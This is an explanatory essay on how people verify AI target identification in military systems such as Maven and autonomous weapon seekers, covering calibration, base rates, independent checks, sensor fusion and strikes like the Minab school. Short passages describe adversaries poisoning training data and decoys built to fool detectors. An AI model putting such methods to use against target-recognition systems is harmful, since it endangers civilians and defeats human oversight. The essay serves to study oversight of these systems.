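# Human verification of AI target identification in networked targeting systems and autonomous weapon seekers

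## How a target is identified and attacked

Target identification is the part of a military attack in which a force works out what an object is and whether it wants to strike it and is permitted to. For most of the history of air warfare, people did this themselves by looking out of a cockpit or at a photograph or radar screen. Armed forces now do part of this work with machine-learning models, which are programs that developers train on large numbers of labelled examples so that they can label something new. A label that a model produces this way, such as "missile launcher", is a learned identification. Some of these models run in an off-board system, which is the sensors, networks and software outside the weapon that find possible targets and usually propose them to people. Others run in an onboard seeker, which is the sensor and processor that a weapon uses to find, recognise or follow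 its target in flight.

Machine-learning models sometimes misidentify targets, so it matters whether a person can check their identifications. Verification means checking, with the information available, that a proposed target is labeled correctly and that the force may lawfully attack it. An override is any human action that rejects the identification or that cancels, suspends or redirects the attack. A person's opportunity to verify or override depends on when in the attack the model produces its label.

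### The targeting sequence

US planners divide an attack into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use this sequence to ask which parts of an attack a machine carries out. Soldiers and reporters often call the whole process the "kill chain". *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, an article on the military news site Task & Purpose, explains the term as the process of identifying and striking targets.

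For example, a truck carrying a ballistic missile might move between hiding places. A satellite image shows a large vehicle at the edge of a forest that was not there the day before (find). A drone flies over and determines the vehicle's exact position (fix), then keeps it in view when it drives off (track). Staff at a headquarters decide whether to attack it, check who else is nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval (target). An aircraft releases the weapon (engage), and the drone stays to see what the weapon hit (assess).

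A mobile launcher can move between the time it is photographed at the forest edge and the time the weapon arrives, so the label has to stay with the right vehicle. If the launcher drives under a bridge and a timber lorry comes out the other side, the drone may follow the lorry instead, with the launcher's label and approval still attached. The force would then be about to attack the wrong vehicle, even though the original image was read correctly.

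Each phase also contains several smaller tasks, and a machine may do only some of them. Within "find", Lundgren and Wood point out, software might gather the data, assess it, flag certain objects as hostile, or do any combination of these. They are much less troubled by software that tracks a vehicle a person has already identified than by software that finds the vehicle and then leaves a person to track it. In the second case, someone who receives a vehicle already labelled as a launcher and keeps a camera on it is "involved" in the ordinary sense of the word, but may never have asked whether it is a launcher.

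### What "identification" covers

People who say that a computer identified a target may mean any of five things.

| Step | What it settles | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | A bright shape at the forest edge |
| Classification | What kind of thing it is | "Missile launcher", and not "crane" or "timber lorry" |
| Positive identification | Whether the force is sure enough of what it is, and whose it is, to act | Analysts compare the drone video with radio intercepts and conclude that this is an enemy launcher |
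| Target selection | Whether this is an object the force will attack | Staff pick the launcher ahead of a radar station nearby |
| Authorisation | Whether the attack may go ahead | A commander approves the strike, having considered the farmhouse across the road |

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, which covers the top two rows. A correct label does not settle the other three. The vehicle may be a launcher but belong to a neutral country's army, or stand beside a clinic. So an analyst who agrees that the box on the screen surrounds a launcher has verified the classification, which is only part of verifying the target.

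Official definitions add to the confusion because they differ on whether identifying a target is separate from selecting it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, defines target selection as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, for engagement. In 2026, a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, lists identifying, selecting and engaging as separate functions. Under the US wording, one could truthfully report that a person "selected" a target when that person had only accepted a label.

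### Where the model sits

In an off-board system, the model's output reaches a person before anyone assigns a weapon. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies to the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the steps. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user then picks a target on the screen and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Software like this, which informs or recommends a decision to use force but does not apply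 the force itself, is called a decision-support system.

These systems are attractive because they are fast. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or about one every minute and a half. That rate is for a whole force, with many people working in parallel. It does not show how long anyone spent on a given target or how many of the targets a model had found first. In a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, and it gives no count of the wrong labels that analysts caught or missed.

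An onboard seeker uses the model's output at the end of the attack, to guide the weapon into its target. The crew launches the weapon towards a search area, which sets where and when the seeker may look for a match and attack it. The seeker compares its sensor data with the target description it has been given, and the weapon steers into an object that matches closely enough. The timing of the match determines what the crew can check before firing. With lock-on before launch, the seeker acquires the target while the weapon is still on the aircraft or the ground, so the crew can look at the object and decline to fire. With lock-on after launch, the seeker has not yet found a match when the crew fires, so they can judge only the search area and the target description.

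Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the signals of enemy radars, have been in service for decades. Older seekers look for a fixed signature programmed in advance, such as a radar's frequency or a source of heat, while newer ones use trained models on camera images. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions, expendable drones that circle over an area and dive into a target, and found references to AI in only two of them, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Three years later, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. It also reports that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from route planning to the choice of target by itself, yet it calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous.

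A practical reason for moving the model into the weapon is that the radio link can fail. Most uncrewed systems need a continuous connection to an operator, and CSIS lists jamming, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth as things that can cut it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "last mile targeting" for AI that guides weapons with limited autonomy, or weapons that lose contact with their operators.

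Many weapons use both arrangements, one after the other. For example, off-board software finds a launcher, a person checks the label and approves the strike, and a missile flies to the area, where its seeker recognises a launcher. Machine-learning models have then made two identifications, some minutes apart and from different sensors, and the person has checked only the first. Whether the missile hits the launcher that the person approved depends on how precisely it arrives, how far its seeker searches, and what else is parked in the area.

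US policy classifies these weapons mainly by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, likewise stresses that the definitions depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. A missile with an elaborate trained seeker is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer chooses the particular launcher it attacks, while a much simpler weapon is autonomous if it is instructed to attack any launcher in a valley. The boundary is blurry because it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets "specific target groups", according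 to Just Security's commentary *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The definitions may also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A person is "in the loop" if the attack cannot go ahead until that person acts, and "on the loop" if it goes ahead unless the person steps in. "Out of the loop" means that nobody has a part in the attack once the weapon or system is active. These terms apply to both networked targeting systems and autonomous weapon seekers. For example, an officer who watched while off-board software assigned targets to drones by itself would be on the loop. CSIS expects such software to select and engage targets without a person in the loop soon.

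Calling an officer "in the loop" doesn't show how much checking the officer can do. The term could cover two officers who must each press a button before a strike on the launcher can proceed. One has watched the vehicle for an hour, has radio intercepts that support the identification, and can ask for another pass by the drone. The other has a still image with a yellow box on it and forty more in the queue. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, drew a distinction for Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This has the same limitation, because the second officer's AI counts as "supporting" however little the officer checks.

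Operators of loitering munitions may have less control than the label "human-in-the-loop" suggests. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons that way, meaning that the operator authorises the strike, monitors the weapon over a two-way datalink, and can call it off if the situation changes. Bode and Watts contrast them with the Israeli Harpy, a munition for attacking air defences that analysts often describe as an autonomous weapon, although it is unclear whether any force has used it in that mode. They argue that even with the advertised safeguards, sensor-based targeting may be making control over particular strikes "more nominal than meaningful". I find this concern well argued but would not treat it as a measurement of operators' control, because they worked from public sources and acknowledge that missing data limit what anyone can conclude about it.

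A label can also stop being accurate during an attack. An operator who watches a drone's video and can abort the attack is on the loop for as long as the link holds. If jamming cuts the link and the drone is built to carry on, the operator is out of the loop. A brochure would give the same label to this drone and to one built to break off when it loses contact, even though only the first would continue the attack.

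It is more informative to ask three questions of any such system. What can a person check? With what information? And until when?

When an off-board system proposes a launcher as a target, a person may be able to check the label, the position, whose vehicle it is and who is standing near it, or only the label. The information may come from a separate source or from the same image the model used, in which case a blurred shape that misled the model can mislead the person too. The person can check the proposal until the weapon is released, or for longer if someone can still recall or divert it.

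When a seeker locks on after launch, human verification depends on whether the weapon sends back pictures. If it does, the operator can use them to check the match for as long as the attack can still be aborted, which may be a matter of seconds. If it sends nothing back, the crew can only check before launch. At that point they have a search area, a description of the target, and the latest report of what is in the area.

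## How learned identification goes wrong and what a second check adds

A person who checks a model's labels is useful to the extent that they catch its mistakes. That depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the person misidentifies the same objects as the model.

### From an image to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A detector runs these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. During training, developers give the detector images in which people have marked the launchers, and a procedure adjusts the arithmetic until the output matches those marks as often as possible. Developers do not write a rule such as "eight wheels and a long tube", so they may not know whether the detector is responding to the tube, the vehicle's shadow, or the forest clearings where launchers stood in the training images.

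Given a new image, the detector produces a set of boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. One line of output might be "missile launcher, 0.87". A higher score means the contents of the box more closely match the patterns the model learned for launchers.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a detection. In an off-board system, the software shows analysts only the boxes that score above it. In an onboard seeker, it determines which objects the weapon treats as a match. A threshold low enough to catch a launcher half hidden under trees also lets through many timber lorries, and one high enough to exclude most of the lorries misses the launcher. For a given model and set of images, moving the threshold only trades missed targets for false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both requires a better model or better images.

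The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A headquarters hunting for launchers before they fire may want a low threshold, because analysts can reject lorries flagged by mistake. If a seeker attacks without anyone reviewing the match, a false alarm can lead to a strike on a lorry.

### Why a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90%

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a launcher only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 contain launchers. Many detectors rescale their scores so that those for all the possible labels add up to one, which makes them look like probabilities but doesn't calibrate them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls machine-learning models "inherently probabilistic", which is true in the sense that they work from statistical patterns, but a model can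 do that without being calibrated. Testers can check calibration by collecting many scored boxes whose contents they know, sorting them by score and counting how many at each score contain launchers. If only 60% of the boxes at 0.9 do, the model is overconfident, and the testers can have the software display 0.6 instead.

This correction can fail when a force uses the model somewhere new. Suppose half the objects in the test images were launchers, and those that scored 0.9 included nine launchers for every non-launcher. The force then uses the model in a valley where only one object in 100 is a launcher. There are now 99 other objects for each launcher instead of one, so the odds that an object scoring 0.9 is a launcher fall from 9:1 to 9:99. Only about one in twelve of the objects that the model still scores at 0.9 is a launcher, even if launchers and lorries look exactly as they did in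 the test.

Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that analysts have little official doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images for the US government. She wants the military to adopt computer vision much faster, and she sees the lack of doctrine as an obstacle because organisations without it fall back on manual review. She also concedes that the analysts' caution is a form of risk management, and it seems reasonable when the meaning of a score changes from place to place.

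### Launchers among 10,000 objects

The effect of a human check is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The model finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects. That produces 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so only about 31% of its alerts are right.

The model's overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 objects it labels correctly, is still about 98%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Both figures are high because very few of the objects are launchers, so a bare claim of "98% accuracy" is nearly useless to someone deciding whether to trust an alert.

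Suppose a reviewer now checks every alert against separate evidence, such as radio intercepts or a second drone pass, and accepts 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Of the accepted alerts, 81% are right. If the reviewer sees only the model's image, and so accepts 95% of the true alerts but 60% of the false ones, the check raises the share that is right to only 42%.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Launchers missed |
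|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Reviewer with separate evidence | about 86 | about 20 | 81% | about 14 |
| Reviewer with only the model's image | about 86 | about 119 | 42% | about 14 |

A reviewer's contribution can be measured by dividing the share of true alerts they accept by the share of false alerts they accept. Before review, the model produces 90 true alerts for every 198 false ones, or odds of about 0.45 to 1. A reviewer with separate evidence accepts 95% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 9.5, which raises the odds to about 4.3 to 1. A reviewer with only the model's image accepts 95% of true alerts and 60% of false ones, which raises the odds to only about 0.72 to 1. A reviewer who rejected half of all alerts by tossing a coin would look strict in the records, but their ratio would be one, and the alerts they accepted would be no more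 reliable than before.

Even a good reviewer can't fully make up for rare targets. If the same area held 10 launchers instead of 100, the model would produce 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, and the reviewer with separate evidence would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 4% to only 30%.

A force that wants to search large areas can't realistically do without the model. According to CSIS, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. But searching more images also produces more false alarms. At the rates in the example, a million objects would produce nearly 20,000. A larger search area also gives a seeker more objects to mistake for its target.

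### What makes a check independent

How useful a check is depends on its independence, meaning that its mistakes don't coincide with the model's. Adding reviewers doesn't automatically provide this. Suppose two people each accept 95% of true alerts and 60% of false ones, and an alert needs approval from both. If they make their mistakes independently, 53% of the alerts they both approve will be right. If the same blurred shapes fool both of them because they are looking at the same image, the figure stays close to 42% despite the second approval.

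A second check is independent when it uses evidence that reached the reviewer by a different route, such as an image from another type of sensor, a picture taken on another day, or a report from someone on the ground. It also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the model's label, since people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). A second model trained on the same images helps less than it might appear to, and so does a language model that summarises a detector's output. CSIS reports that language models in Maven can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns in them, but wrong labels can produce patterns that look as orderly as those from correct labels.

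GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an example from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software. An army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't include how many of the alerts were wrong. He may have had good reason to trust them, but a reviewer who accepts everything is as likely to approve a wrong label as a correct one (a ratio of one), so his approval adds no information to the labels.

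### Why models mislabel objects

Changing conditions are the oldest problem. Pierson describes the automatic target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle because changes in weather, lighting and terrain disrupted it. Learned models can handle more variety, but only if their training images included it. A model trained on images of launchers on summer grass may miss a launcher under snow or mistake a snow-covered farm trailer for one. A change of sensor can cause the same errors, since a launcher looks very different in a radar image than in a colour photograph. Snow also makes the image harder for a person to read, but they know that it has snowed and may decide to wait for a better image.

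Models also go out of date. Pierson writes that the US approval process freezes a model at approval, and that secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they would need to retrain it as an adversary adapts. Striveworks (2026) says that many military systems are trained once and seldom updated, so their performance declines. Striveworks has an interest in saying this because it sells software for retraining models, but Pierson, writing from inside government, reaches much the same view.

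Some civilian objects look like military ones. From above, a mobile crane with its boom lowered resembles a missile launcher, because both are long vehicles with a tube on top. To learn the difference, a model needs many images of cranes that people have labeled "not a launcher". Pierson says that these negative examples often matter as much as images of the targets, and that developers find them hard to get. Finer distinctions need even more data. She points out that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone planning a strike may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, both Soviet-designed.

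Unlike bad weather, decoys are designed to be mistaken for the target, and their designers can improve them after each failure. A good decoy often fools people too, so a reviewer working from the same picture may repeat the software's error. Observation over several hours or evidence from another kind of sensor is more likely to expose the decoy. Camouflage causes the opposite error, a missed target. Analysts who only review alerts will never discover these misses, because the software doesn't flag targets it fails to detect.

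The training data may be corrupt. The people who label the images make mistakes, and an adversary with access to the data could alter images or labels. Deliberate corruption is hard to detect if it affects only rare cases, since the model can still do well on an ordinary test. A second model trained on the same data would share the fault. A human analyst's judgment does not depend on that data, so it provides an independent check in this respect even when the analyst looks at the same picture.

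### Stale records and the Minab school

A target's label can also be wrong because it is out of date. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the strike killed nearly 200 people, including an estimated 120 children. US records still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

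Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the military compound by 2017 and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. In 2019, a US analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times reports that analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years but that nobody updated the database. Images used for the strike were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

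The school strike in Iran doesn't look like a detector's mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound probably came from a list of fixed targets the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Zee News adds that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned. But the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, and most of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

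Maven may still have mattered, because some people were counting on it as a check. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff at US Central Command expected the software to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in them. If both accounts are right, staff relied on Maven to test the records it depended on, so what looked like a second check added no new information about the building.

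A more independent check could have been as simple as looking at a current satellite image. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag conflicts for a person to examine. Even the age of a record is useful. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting platform displayed alerts about old data and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside.

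### A correct label on an object that may not be attacked

The errors described so far all involve wrong labels. An accurate label can also lead to an unlawful attack, since a detector may correctly identify a vehicle without indicating whether it is carrying soldiers or farm workers.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

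The model succeeded at object detection because it found a real vehicle that people had missed. An accuracy table would list this as a correct detection whether or not Barakat's account is true.

The two kinds of error therefore call for different checks. A sharper image may be enough to tell a launcher from a crane, but analysts usually need to watch for longer or find information from outside the image to learn who is in a vehicle or what a building is now used for.

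### Published accuracy figures

Few public figures exist for the accuracy of military detectors, and most are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites one from the project's first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in December 2017. After a week, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections were wrong in the early models that special forces used in Somalia. During one raid there, however, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen.

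These figures come from different theatres, but both could be true of a single model. "Accuracy" may be the share of all objects that the model labelled correctly, while the Somalia figure covers only its alerts. In the launcher example, the detector was 98% accurate but wrong in 69% of its alerts. To work out from the 80% figure how far an analyst should have trusted an alert, one would also need the false-alarm rate, the threshold and the mix of objects in the video.

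Since then, officials have mostly published figures for speed. In May 2025, the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the NGA says Maven distinguishes objects from non-objects with "high accuracy". In April 2026, Striveworks announced that its software had kept its accuracy across several US Navy vessels and different sea states, but published no numbers. Pierson calls the technology mature and writes of models that outperform people working alone, also without figures. Bloomberg published a comparison of Maven with human analysts in 2024, but no field test of Maven's detectors from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The armed forces may well hold such results in secret.

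This means no public evidence supports a common argument for these systems, that they identify targets at least as well as people do. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team told Manson "the machine can't be worse than a human" after recalling a friendly-fire incident in 2011 that he believed an algorithm would have prevented. People do make terrible identification errors, and an algorithm might have caught that one. But to show that machines do better overall, a test would have to give people and machines the same images under the same conditions and count false alarms as well as targets found.

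International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of simulated trials run by the company Vals AI. Maven's image detectors are different models, and trials on one site can't give an error rate for targets in general. But the result illustrates why a second check should be independent of the model it checks. Someone who checked this model by running it many times and taking the majority answer would almost always have got the wrong answer.

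Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced the Maven software in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased afterward and that nothing indicated the software had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to claims that the software's benefit is proven, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that its algorithms aided is still classified, and a change in how often or where US forces attacked could have had the same effect.

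## Off-board systems: where people can check a proposed target

After an off-board system proposes a target, several people usually handle it before anyone fires. Any of them may be able to stop the attack, but the later ones mostly see what their colleagues passed on, not the original evidence.

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the next month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

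Most public information about Maven comes from demonstrations, exercises and interviews. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with soldiers and developers and a visit to one exercise, but leaves out operational details because the system is in use. It lists the steps soldiers practise: finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to units, and firing.

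The table follows a target through a similar sequence. It combines public descriptions of Maven with ordinary US targeting practice. The last column lists the information an investigator would need to retrace the decision, because public accounts don't show how much of it Maven saves.

| Step | What the person sees | What they can compare it with | What they can reject | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
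| Sensor feed | An image, video or signal | Older images, another sensor | A feed that is too old or too poor | Sensor, time and place |
| Model label | A box with a label, perhaps a score | The picture inside the box | The label | Model version, score, analyst's decision |
| Fused track | One symbol on a map | The separate reports behind it | A report about some other object | Which reports the software joined |
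| Nomination | An entry in a target list | The intelligence file | The entry | Who nominated it, and on what evidence |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | A description, a map and a harm estimate | No-strike list, current images | The attack, or its timing or weapon | The advice and the facts behind it |
| Weapon match | Ranked options | Knowledge of the units and weapons | The top option | Options shown and option chosen |
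| Approval | All of the above in summary | Answers from analysts and lawyers | The strike | Name, time and what was on the screen |
| Last look | Live video, or only coordinates | The image used for approval | The release | Video and any call to abort |

### Feeds and labels

Suppose a drone films the launcher at the edge of the forest and Maven draws a yellow box around it. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst can check the label with little effort at this point, because the picture is on the same screen and nobody has planned a strike yet.

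The design of the display affects how well people can check a proposed target. Interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson describes early trials in Somalia. The detectors processed each video frame separately, so their marks flickered and distracted the analysts. The team also had to choose between outlining a person with a box and covering them with a blob, and a blob could hide whatever the person was carrying on their shoulder, so an analyst couldn't check whether it was a weapon.

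The analyst also needs to know which model produced the label. Probasco says that users choose which algorithms to run on the data. A poor choice can make the labels much less reliable. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Someone later in the targeting process who received only the labels would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

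US military tests in 2024 found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. The figures are old and don't separate missed targets from false alarms, but they are a reason for analysts to look at the image before accepting Maven's label.

Rejected labels are worth saving because, without them, nobody can later work out how often the model raised a false alarm or whether a particular analyst ever rejected anything.

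### How fusion hides the source of a label

Fusion software combines reports from several sensors into one track, a running record of what an object is, where it is and where it is going. It joins reports that are close together in place and time and seem to describe the same kind of object.

In the launcher case, the drone's video might produce the label "missile launcher". A radar satellite detects a large metal object nearby, and an antenna picks up military radio traffic from the same wood. The software combines all three into a single symbol marked "missile launcher", which three sensors appear to support. But the radar would respond much the same way to a timber lorry, and the radio traffic may come from a command post 200 metres away. The symbol doesn't show that only the video supports the word "launcher".

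Several reports may also come from the same source. For example, an analyst might write up the drone's detection, and an allied headquarters might repeat it in a daily summary. Maven takes in documents as well as sensor data, so the detection, the write-up and the summary could all appear as evidence for the launcher.

Counting repeated reports as independent can greatly inflate an approver's confidence. In the valley from the earlier example, one object in 100 is a launcher. If a report of a launcher is ten times as likely when the object is one as when it isn't, a single report raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about a 9% chance. Three independent reports raise them to about 10:1, or 91%. If all three repeat the same drone video, the chance is still 9%, but an approver who counts them separately will believe it is 91%.

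A user can undo some of this. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, saying in a demonstration that Maven's display lets users "select-deselect different types of data". A reviewer could switch off the drone layer and see whether anything else still points to a launcher. This test works only if the written reports carry a tag linking them to the drone video, because untagged reports stay on the screen and look like separate confirmation.

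Security rules can also hide the source. Probasco describes how Maven limits data and adapts the screen to each user's role and clearance, which allows allies to share the system. An approver without the required clearance may therefore see a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

A single shared system also removes handovers between staffs. Manson told Hendrix that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, wanted to bypass the separate intelligence staff and give AI directly to the people who run operations. According to CSIS, Stanley said people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Retyping coordinates causes mistakes, which Probasco rightly counts against the old process. But each handover also gave another person a chance to ask why a target had been identified as a launcher, and a system that removes handovers has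 to provide another point for asking that question.

### From detection to nomination

A Maven user can nominate a detected object as a possible target with a few clicks, which Stanley described in the demonstration as "left click, right click, left click".

The analyst saw a blurred shape with a score of 0.62, but after those clicks the next person sees a row in a list that reads "missile launcher", with coordinates and a priority. If the image and score aren't attached to the row, it looks the same as the row for a launcher that three analysts watched all morning.

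US support for Ukraine shows how little information a recipient might get. From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations on as "points of interest", a name meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting. Kraus reports that these packages often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps passed on 70 of them on some days and 267 on its busiest. A recipient with only those details can tell how old the sighting is and can send a drone to look, but can't tell how the Americans identified the object. There may also be little time to look. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it.

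Staff who manage the target list can reject an entry because the evidence is thin, because it duplicates another entry, or because the object isn't worth a weapon. The system needs to keep a record of the rejection. Otherwise the model may flag a rejected timber lorry again the next day, and a new reviewer will assess it without knowing about the earlier decision. If the lorry is flagged every day for a week, and reviewers decide independently and wrongly accept one false alert in ten, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of them will accept it.

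### Legal and civilian-harm review

Military lawyers and specialists in civilian harm usually receive a description of the target, a map and an estimate of who else the attack might hurt. They can compare these with the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals. CSIS says Maven also displays where civilians are. The lawyers and specialists can advise against the attack or ask for a smaller weapon, a different angle or a later hour.

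This review tends to take the identification as given. If the launcher is really a timber lorry, the staff will estimate the danger to the family in the farmhouse but count the driver as a soldier. They could follow the procedure correctly and report that they expect no civilian deaths, and the attack would still kill a civilian. To catch the error, they would have to go back to the drone video, which lawyers aren't specifically trained to interpret and may not be allowed to see.

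The no-strike list is also only as reliable as the records behind it. A hospital missing from the list gets no blue box, and the outdated US record of the school in Minab shows that such errors can last for years.

The time available to check a target varies widely. Staff can study a bridge for weeks before they attack it, but they may have only minutes to check a moving launcher. Planners call the launcher a dynamic target, meaning one that moves or that nobody had picked in advance.

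Public accounts of Maven say little about this step, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence it shows a lawyer. In the demonstration that Truthdig describes, the detection goes straight from nomination to software that generates ways to attack it. This was a presentation at a Palantir event, so it doesn't show that forces skip legal review, and Probasco lists narrowing the targets to lawful ones as a separate step.

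The Pentagon has also cut the staff who might study whether such reviews work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and halved the staff of its main testing office, according to a Brennan Center for Justice report cited in an article that SoylentNews reposted.

### Matching a weapon and approving the strike

Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft, vehicle or other weapon should attack the target, Tom's Hardware reports. In Stanley's demonstration the choice was a heavy machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle, according to a press report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the proposals also cover the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer can reject the top option, for instance because they know the road to the target is blocked.

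The ranking can also affect civilians, because the fastest option may be an aircraft carrying a larger bomb than the lawyers assumed when they reviewed the harm estimate. If the officer changes the weapon after that review, someone has to redo the estimate.

Maven then sends the request up the chain of command for approval. The approver has the broadest view of anyone in the process, with the label, position, harm estimate and weapon on one screen, but is also the most steps removed from the drone video. By now "launcher" has appeared on the track and in the target list, legal review and weapon plan. Four groups of people seem to have confirmed the label, but only one analyst looked at the video and the rest relied on that analyst. A wrong label can get this far even if nobody after the analyst makes a mistake.

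An approver can check a proposed target by asking who last looked at the image, when they looked, and what else the object could be. Displaying the original image and its date beside the approval button would also help. Investigators reviewing a strike later need a record of what the approver knew, as well as the approver's name and the time of approval.

### The last look

An officer with live video can compare the scene with the image the approver used. The vehicle may have moved, a bus may have stopped beside it, or the drone may have switched to the wrong vehicle at the bridge. Any of these is a reason to hold fire.

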